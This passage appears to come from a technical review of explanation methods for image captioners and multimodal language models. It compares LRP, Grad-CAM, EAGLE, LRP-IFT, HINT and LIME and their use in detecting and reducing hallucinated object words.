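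The other argument is that a partly randomised network keeps much of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful heatmap should leave that surface blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that when random weights combine two equal-sized groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

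They also found that the two kinds of test rank the methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they covered the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another and measured how the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check. Yona and Greenfeld made a different criticism of the check in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). According to Binder and colleagues, they argued that some methods seem to fail because of the chosen task and would not fail on another.

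Binder and colleagues accept that the check still works as a yes-or-no test of whether a heatmap depends on the model. By that standard, their reply defends LRP better than it defends Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps even when every layer was random, so learned lower layers cannot explain that result.

If Guided Backpropagation hardly depends on the network's weights but still does well at masking and pointing on the captioner, both tests may partly reward tracing the outlines of prominent objects. That could also explain LRP's good results. The word ablation and the contrast between positive and negative scores are better evidence for LRP, since outline tracing cannot produce either. Neither side of this dispute ran its checks on a captioner.

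### Telling hallucinated words from correct ones

The most practical test is whether heatmaps can be used to detect wrong words. Sun and colleagues collected 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated uses by Ada-LSTM of the 20 most frequent object words in Flickr30K. They reduced each heatmap to a single number, such as its mean or maximum, and calculated how well that number separates the two groups. They measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a random correct word gets a higher number than a random hallucinated one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

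| Number taken from the heatmap | LRP | Grad-CAM | Attention | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 0.439 | 0.462 |
| Median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.531 | 0.432 | 0.465 |
| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

Five percent of pixels score below the 5% quantile, so for LRP it reflects the strength of the opposing evidence. It separates hallucinated words from correct ones better than the maximum, which hardly separates them. Hallucinated words apparently have supporting pixels about as strong as those of correct words but more evidence against them, which an attention map cannot show. Guided Grad-CAM's values below 0.5 mean that its low scores rank the two groups in the wrong order, which fits the finding that the signs of its scores mean little.

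But the captioner already computes a number that separates correct words from hallucinated ones about as well as LRP does. This number, 1 − β, is the share of the context representation that comes from the image, and it has an AUC of 0.601. With this many words, the standard error of one such AUC is about 0.014, so LRP's lead of 0.002 is negligible. LRP's lead of 0.04 over attention is less likely to be chance, although the comparison uses the best of four numbers for each method. None of these scores would be useful for flagging hallucinated words, since even LRP's best one ranks the correct word above the hallucinated one only three times in five.

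Some of this weakness may come from the labels. Two fifths of the words were counted as hallucinated, and the list includes loose terms such as "background" and "person" as well as near-synonyms such as "boy", "children" and "man", so some of the errors may be disagreements about wording.

Hallucinations also have more than one cause. Sun and colleagues show six heatmaps for hallucinated words. In five of them, from captions such as "A bedroom with a bed a chair and a television", negative relevance dominates, which suggests that the word came mainly from the language prior. The sixth caption is "A man holding a banana in his hand", but the man is holding a yellow frisbee. The heatmap shows strong positive relevance on the frisbee because the model used the picture but misread it. A detector that looks for weak visual support would miss this mistake, since the heatmap looks like that of a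 correct word. A person can still use the heatmap to see which object caused the confusion.

### The same questions for newer models

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, ask much the same questions of multimodal language models: which parts of the picture led to a word, and how far the word depended on the picture at all. Their method, EAGLE, never looks inside the network. It cuts the picture into about 64 regions, shows the model different selections of them, and reads off the probability of the word $w$. A selection $S$ from the full set of regions $V$ gets the score

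$$F(S) = p(w \mid S) + \big(1 - p(w \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first term is high if the selected regions are enough for the model to predict the word, and the second is high if the model can't predict the word without them. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the score most. For 64 regions, this takes 2,080 rounds of inference.

Chen and colleagues separate visual evidence from language priors by tracking the word's probability as they add the regions and summing how far it rises above its lowest point. If the probability stays flat, the model would generate the word regardless of the image. They prefer this to comparing the full image with a blank one, because the probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears. The result plays a similar role to 1 − β and works in models without such a gate. Unlike LRP, it doesn't identify which earlier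 words mattered.

They compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods, iGOS++ and LLaVA-CAM, and with TAM, which uses the network's internal activations. These are the results for single words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Method | Highest point inside the box | Probability as regions are added (higher is better) | Probability as regions are removed (lower is better) | Seconds per explanation |
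|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 436 |
| iGOS++ | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 53 |
| TAM | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 5 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 25 |

EAGLE has a large lead in the two middle columns partly because it searches for regions that raise the probability when present and lower it when absent, which is what those columns measure. Its lead is smaller on the pointing score, which is more independent of that search. The pointing score is also more lenient than correctness, because only the heatmap's highest point has to fall inside the box. Chen and colleagues did not include LRP in the comparison, so the results don't show whether EAGLE's seven minutes of searching finds anything that LRP's one backward pass would miss.

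EAGLE's analysis of hallucinations found several cases like the frisbee. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a picture, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it once Chen and colleagues covered the head of the fork. EAGLE finds these regions by explaining the answer the model should have given, so someone must already know that the model is wrong.

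## Can the explanations help a model name fewer absent objects?

During training, the human caption shows when a captioner has chosen a wrong word, and an explanation can then identify the features behind the mistake. Sun and colleagues built a training method on this idea, LRP-inference fine-tuning (LRP-IFT). They compare it to a person seeing a green banana and updating their idea of a banana's colour but not its shape.

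### Training on a re-weighted prediction

LRP-IFT takes a captioner that already works and trains it for one more pass through the data. It handles each word as follows:

1. The model predicts a word as usual. If this is a stop-word, the method keeps the prediction and goes straight to step 5.
2. LRP divides the word's score among the entries of the context representation $c$ and the hidden state $h$. It goes back through the last layer only.
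3. The method divides the relevance scores of $c$ by the largest of them in absolute value and adds 1, which gives every entry a weight between 0 and 2. It does the same for $h$.
4. It multiplies each entry by its weight, and the last layer predicts again.
5. It compares the new prediction with the human caption and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

For captioners trained only with cross-entropy, the loss mixes the two predictions:

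$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}(p, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\hat{p}, y)$$

Here $p$ is the first prediction, $\hat{p}$ is the re-weighted one and $y$ is the human caption. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so both predictions count equally. For captioners also trained on CIDEr, $\hat{p}$ replaces $p$ during reinforcement learning.

In the earlier example, $c = (2, 1)$ has relevance (2, −0.5), which gives weights of (2, 0.75). The hidden state $h = (1, 1)$ has relevance (1, −0.5), which gives weights of (2, 0.5). Applying these weights changes the summed features from (3, 2) to (6, 1.25) and raises the word's score from 2 to 5.375.

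Suppose this word is wrong, and the right answer is a rival whose final-layer weights are (0, 0.5). If the vocabulary contains only these two words, the wrong word's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99. The higher probability gives training a larger error to correct. The gradient on the wrong word's first weight rises from 2.19 to 5.95, while the gradient on its second weight falls from 1.46 to 1.24, so the correction concentrates on the first feature, the one that supported the mistake.

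If the word had been right, re-weighting would have shrunk the same gradients in size from 0.81 and 0.54 to 0.05 and 0.01. So in this example, the model learns more from a mistake and almost nothing from a word it already gets right. The unweighted half of the mixed loss keeps some ordinary training on the correct words.

LRP-IFT uses little of LRP. Within a single layer, an entry's relevance is roughly its value times its weight, which a plain gradient method could also supply. LRP-IFT doesn't use the pixel heatmaps or the rule for attention, so good results from it wouldn't show that either is faithful to the model. It also doesn't directly push the model to rely more on the image. It strengthens whatever supported the word, whether that came from the image or the text, and because $c$ and $h$ are scaled separately, the scaled values don't show which mattered more.

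### Results on frequent words

Sun and colleagues used mean average precision (mAP) to measure how reliably a model is right when it uses a frequent object word. They scored 20 such words for Flickr30K and 25 for MSCOCO2017. For each model, they compared LRP-IFT with ordinary fine-tuning under the same settings. The numbers below show mAP after ordinary fine-tuning, then after LRP-IFT.

| Captioner | Encoder | Earlier training | Flickr30K | MSCOCO2017 |
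|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-LSTM | VGG16 | Cross-entropy and CIDEr | 52.95 → 54.47 | 72.29 → 73.85 |
| Ada-LSTM | Faster R-CNN | Cross-entropy and CIDEr | 63.84 → 64.61 | 78.57 → 80.55 |
| MH-FC | VGG16 | Cross-entropy and CIDEr | 55.98 → 57.71 | 73.74 → 73.42 |
| MH-FC | Faster R-CNN | Cross-entropy and CIDEr | 64.46 → 64.98 | 78.10 → 77.71 |
| Ada-LSTM | VGG16 | Cross-entropy only | 58.53 → 60.80 | 73.65 → 74.00 |
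| Ada-LSTM | Faster R-CNN | Cross-entropy only | 60.70 → 65.01 | 79.06 → 79.80 |
| MH-FC | VGG16 | Cross-entropy only | 55.50 → 59.23 | 77.15 → 76.87 |
| MH-FC | Faster R-CNN | Cross-entropy only | 64.08 → 66.10 | 81.02 → 81.16 |

All eight Flickr30K models improved, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, with an average of 2.1. On MSCOCO2017, five of the eight models improved and the other three, all MH-FC models, got slightly worse, for an average gain of 0.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that the MSCOCO2017 models have less bias to remove because the dataset has more training data and a more balanced vocabulary. They add that MH-FC may gain little there because its attention already locates objects well.

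The table has no error bars, so a change of a few tenths of a point could be noise, but the overall direction probably isn't. If each change were a coin toss, 13 or more of the 16 would be improvements only about 1% of the time, although the models share data and aren't fully independent.

The same table shows a larger effect that is unrelated to LRP. On MSCOCO2017, the four baselines trained only with cross-entropy average 2.0 points higher in mAP than the four also trained on CIDEr. This fits Rohrbach and colleagues' earlier finding that CIDEr training often increases hallucination. But skipping the CIDEr stage lowers the caption scores, and Flickr30K doesn't show the same consistent difference.

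LRP-IFT mostly preserved the quality of whole sentences, though CIDEr fell in 12 of the 16 models, usually by about a point or less. The main exceptions were the two MSCOCO2017 Ada-LSTM models trained only with cross-entropy, whose CIDEr fell from 96.2 to 92.3 and from 107.4 to 103.0. Their mAP rose by only 0.35 and 0.74. The other four sentence scores changed by at most 0.8 points in every model.

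### What the measure leaves out

mAP on frequent words is a narrow test of hallucination. In one example, LRP-IFT changed a woman's "shirt" to a "tank top". "Shirt" is on the list of scored words and "tank top" is not, so the change would have helped the score even if the new word had been wrong. CHAIR would have been a broader test, but Sun and colleagues didn't report it.

They also left out recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mention. They explain that they wanted captions grounded in the image, not a list of everything in it. That is a reasonable goal, but without recall it's hard to tell whether a model has become better at recognizing objects or just less likely to use common words.

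Sun and colleagues looked up the rarest word in each picture's human captions and counted how often it occurs in the training data, to find out which pictures benefit. For most models, this word was rarer on average for pictures whose CIDEr score improved than for those whose score fell. For one MH-FC model on MSCOCO2017, the average counts were 118.7 for pictures that improved and 139.0 for those that got worse. They mention only one exception, but their figures show two, both Ada-LSTM models trained on Flickr30K with cross-entropy alone. One of these had the largest mAP gain in the study.

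They conclude that explanations help most where training data is scarce, and cite similar results in estimating people's ages from photographs. But I would expect almost any change to a captioner to produce some of this pattern, because captions with rare words probably start with low scores, which have more room to rise than to fall.

### Would random weights work as well?

The paper lacks a comparison between LRP-IFT and a version with random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning is a fair baseline, but it can't show whether the benefit comes from LRP-IFT's particular weights or from disturbing the features in any way. An earlier method had the same problem.

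Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained models to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), ranks image regions twice, once by how important people found them and once by the gradient of the correct answer's score. The loss penalises every pair of regions that the two rankings put in a different order. Unlike LRP-IFT, HINT needs human annotations. For questions about pictures, these were maps of where people looked, covering about 6% of the data. For captions, they were object outlines that people had drawn for another purpose.

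HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures in which the common answers differ between training and test. The usual answer to a question about sport might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. Training the attention weights directly to match the human maps left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues also hid image regions one at a time and measured the effect on the model's score. This effect had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with attention, which is more evidence that attention maps are a poor guide to what a model uses.

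The captioning results were much weaker. CIDEr rose from 90 to 92 on a split of the data with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 106 to 104 on the standard split.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then repeated the VQA-CP experiment with the wrong regions. HINT reached 48.2% accuracy with the human maps, 48.0% with maps that marked irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random maps, compared with 40.1% without HINT. Even training with a penalty that pushed every answer's score towards zero, applied to just 1% of the data, gave 48.9%. They concluded that HINT worked by making the model forget the training set's answer patterns, since its accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%.

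This shows that a gain can look convincing even when the explanation contributes nothing to it. It doesn't show that LRP-IFT works the same way, because VQA-CP is designed to reward forgetting, while Flickr30K's test captions come from the same collection as its training captions.

The nearest thing to a random control comes from another study by Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2020). They applied the same weights, 1 plus the scaled relevance, to image classifiers that must learn new categories from one or five examples each. They trained the classifiers on general photographs and tested them on birds, cars, places and plants.

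With five examples per category, a classifier called CAN improved on all four test sets, from 63.1% to 66.6% on birds and from 50.5% to 53.3% on plants. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.4 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Another classifier, RelationNet, gained less than a point on each. Its training also had to include the unweighted loss, because explanations make little sense early on, when the classifier is still poor. LRP-IFT avoids most of that problem by starting from captioners that already work.

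The study also compared explanation-guided training of RelationNet with a version that added random noise to the features inside the image encoder. With one example per category, explanation-guided training scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the noise version on three test sets and 0.1 lower on the fourth. The confidence intervals overlap in every case. So, at least for this classifier, LRP weights did only slightly better than noise, if at all.

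Samek's published views on such methods have become more guarded. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), he and four co-authors wrote that they "firmly believe" explanation methods will become indispensable for building better, safer and fairer models. In *Beyond explaining* (2023), Weber, Lapuschkin, Binder and Samek surveyed methods that use explanations to improve models and ran their own experiments. They concluded that the benefits can be significant but depend on the model, dataset and explanation method, so these techniques need careful use. The uneven results of LRP-IFT fit that conclusion well.

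### Shifting relevance while the model writes

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance without any training, while a multimodal language model generates text. Its method, LIME (Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement), is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name. The paper takes its relevance scores from AttnLRP but doesn't cite the 2022 captioning paper, so it is parallel work.

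At each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, which carries the information it passes on. LIME leaves the model's parameters alone and adds small corrections to these keys and values. Before each new token, it adjusts the corrections in seven gradient steps to reduce the following loss, and afterwards discards them:

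$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{\exp(\Phi_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\Phi_k/\tau)} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\Delta \,\|\, p)$$

$P$ is the set of image tokens, $\Phi_i$ is the relevance of token $i$, and the sum over $k$ covers both image and text tokens. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes high relevance from low. The first term rewards moving relevance from the text to the image. The second penalises next-token probabilities $p_\Delta$ that differ from the original ones, $p$. This approach counters language priors more directly than LRP-IFT, which strengthens both textual and visual features.

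Allouche and Keshet tested LIME with CHAIR on detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO pictures:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) | Hallucinated share of object mentions (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0 → 42.7 | 15.8 → 13.0 | 75.2 → 72.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46.0 → 44.5 | 12.5 → 12.0 | 64.3 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 → 21.2 | 9.1 → 8.2 | 55.1 → 56.5 |

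LLaVA's lower recall suggests that some of its improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the hallucinated share of its mentions also fell. With 500 pictures, chance is very unlikely to explain LLaVA's drop of 9.3 points but could easily explain Qwen-VL-Chat's drop of 1.5 points. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is in between.

These are older models, and a stronger one has less room to improve. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LIME raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.5% to 91.7%, but it raised the accuracy of MiniCPM-o 4.5, a 2026 model, only from 92.2% to 93.9%.

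### Does the direction of the shift matter?

Allouche and Keshet ran the random control that LRP-IFT lacks. They kept LIME's settings fixed, changed only which tokens gained or lost relevance, and asked LLaVA whether objects were in the picture:

| Change to relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24 |
| Raise it on random tokens | 83.35 |
| Raise it on all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44 |
| Raise it only on the object's region | 92.12 |
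| Lower it on all image tokens | 82.65 |
| Lower it only on the object's region | 79.82 |

Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect, so LIME's gain depends on which tokens it targets. Lowering relevance on the image did little damage, perhaps because image tokens already had only about 10% of the total relevance. The object's own region matters most, whether relevance is raised or lowered.

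They also compared individual answers on 100 questions. The image's share of the relevance rose by 0.121 on average where LIME corrected a wrong answer, but by only 0.031 where the answer stayed wrong.

According to the paper, both tests used only questions about objects that were in the picture, because the object's region had to be known. A wrong answer therefore means the model missed an object, not that it invented one. The F1 scores reported with the first test cast some doubt on this description. If every object had been present, an accuracy of 83% would give an F1 of about 91%, but the paper reports an F1 of 83%. Either way, the CHAIR results are better evidence about absent objects, though they lack a random control.

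LIME isn't given the object's location, but it raised the share of LLaVA's image relevance inside the object's box from 27% to 35%. The loss alone favours spreading relevance evenly over the picture. Allouche and Keshet argue that the frozen model prevents this, because small corrections have the most effect along paths the model already responds to. If so, LIME should help most when the model has picked up the right evidence but given it too little influence. It may help less when the model misreads the image, as when a captioner mistook a frisbee for a banana.

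The method is slow because every token requires several rounds of relevance propagation and computing gradients through the relevance scores. LLaVA's speed fell from 3.02 tokens per second to 0.32, and peak memory rose from 26 to 35 gigabytes. A 150-token description would take nearly eight minutes instead of 50 seconds. Reducing the number of steps from seven to five cuts the slowdown from 9.4 times to 6.7 times, but lowers accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 90.3% to 88.8%. MemVR, a rival method that modifies the model's hidden representations without computing relevance, reached 88.5% on the same questions and took only 4% longer than the unmodified model.
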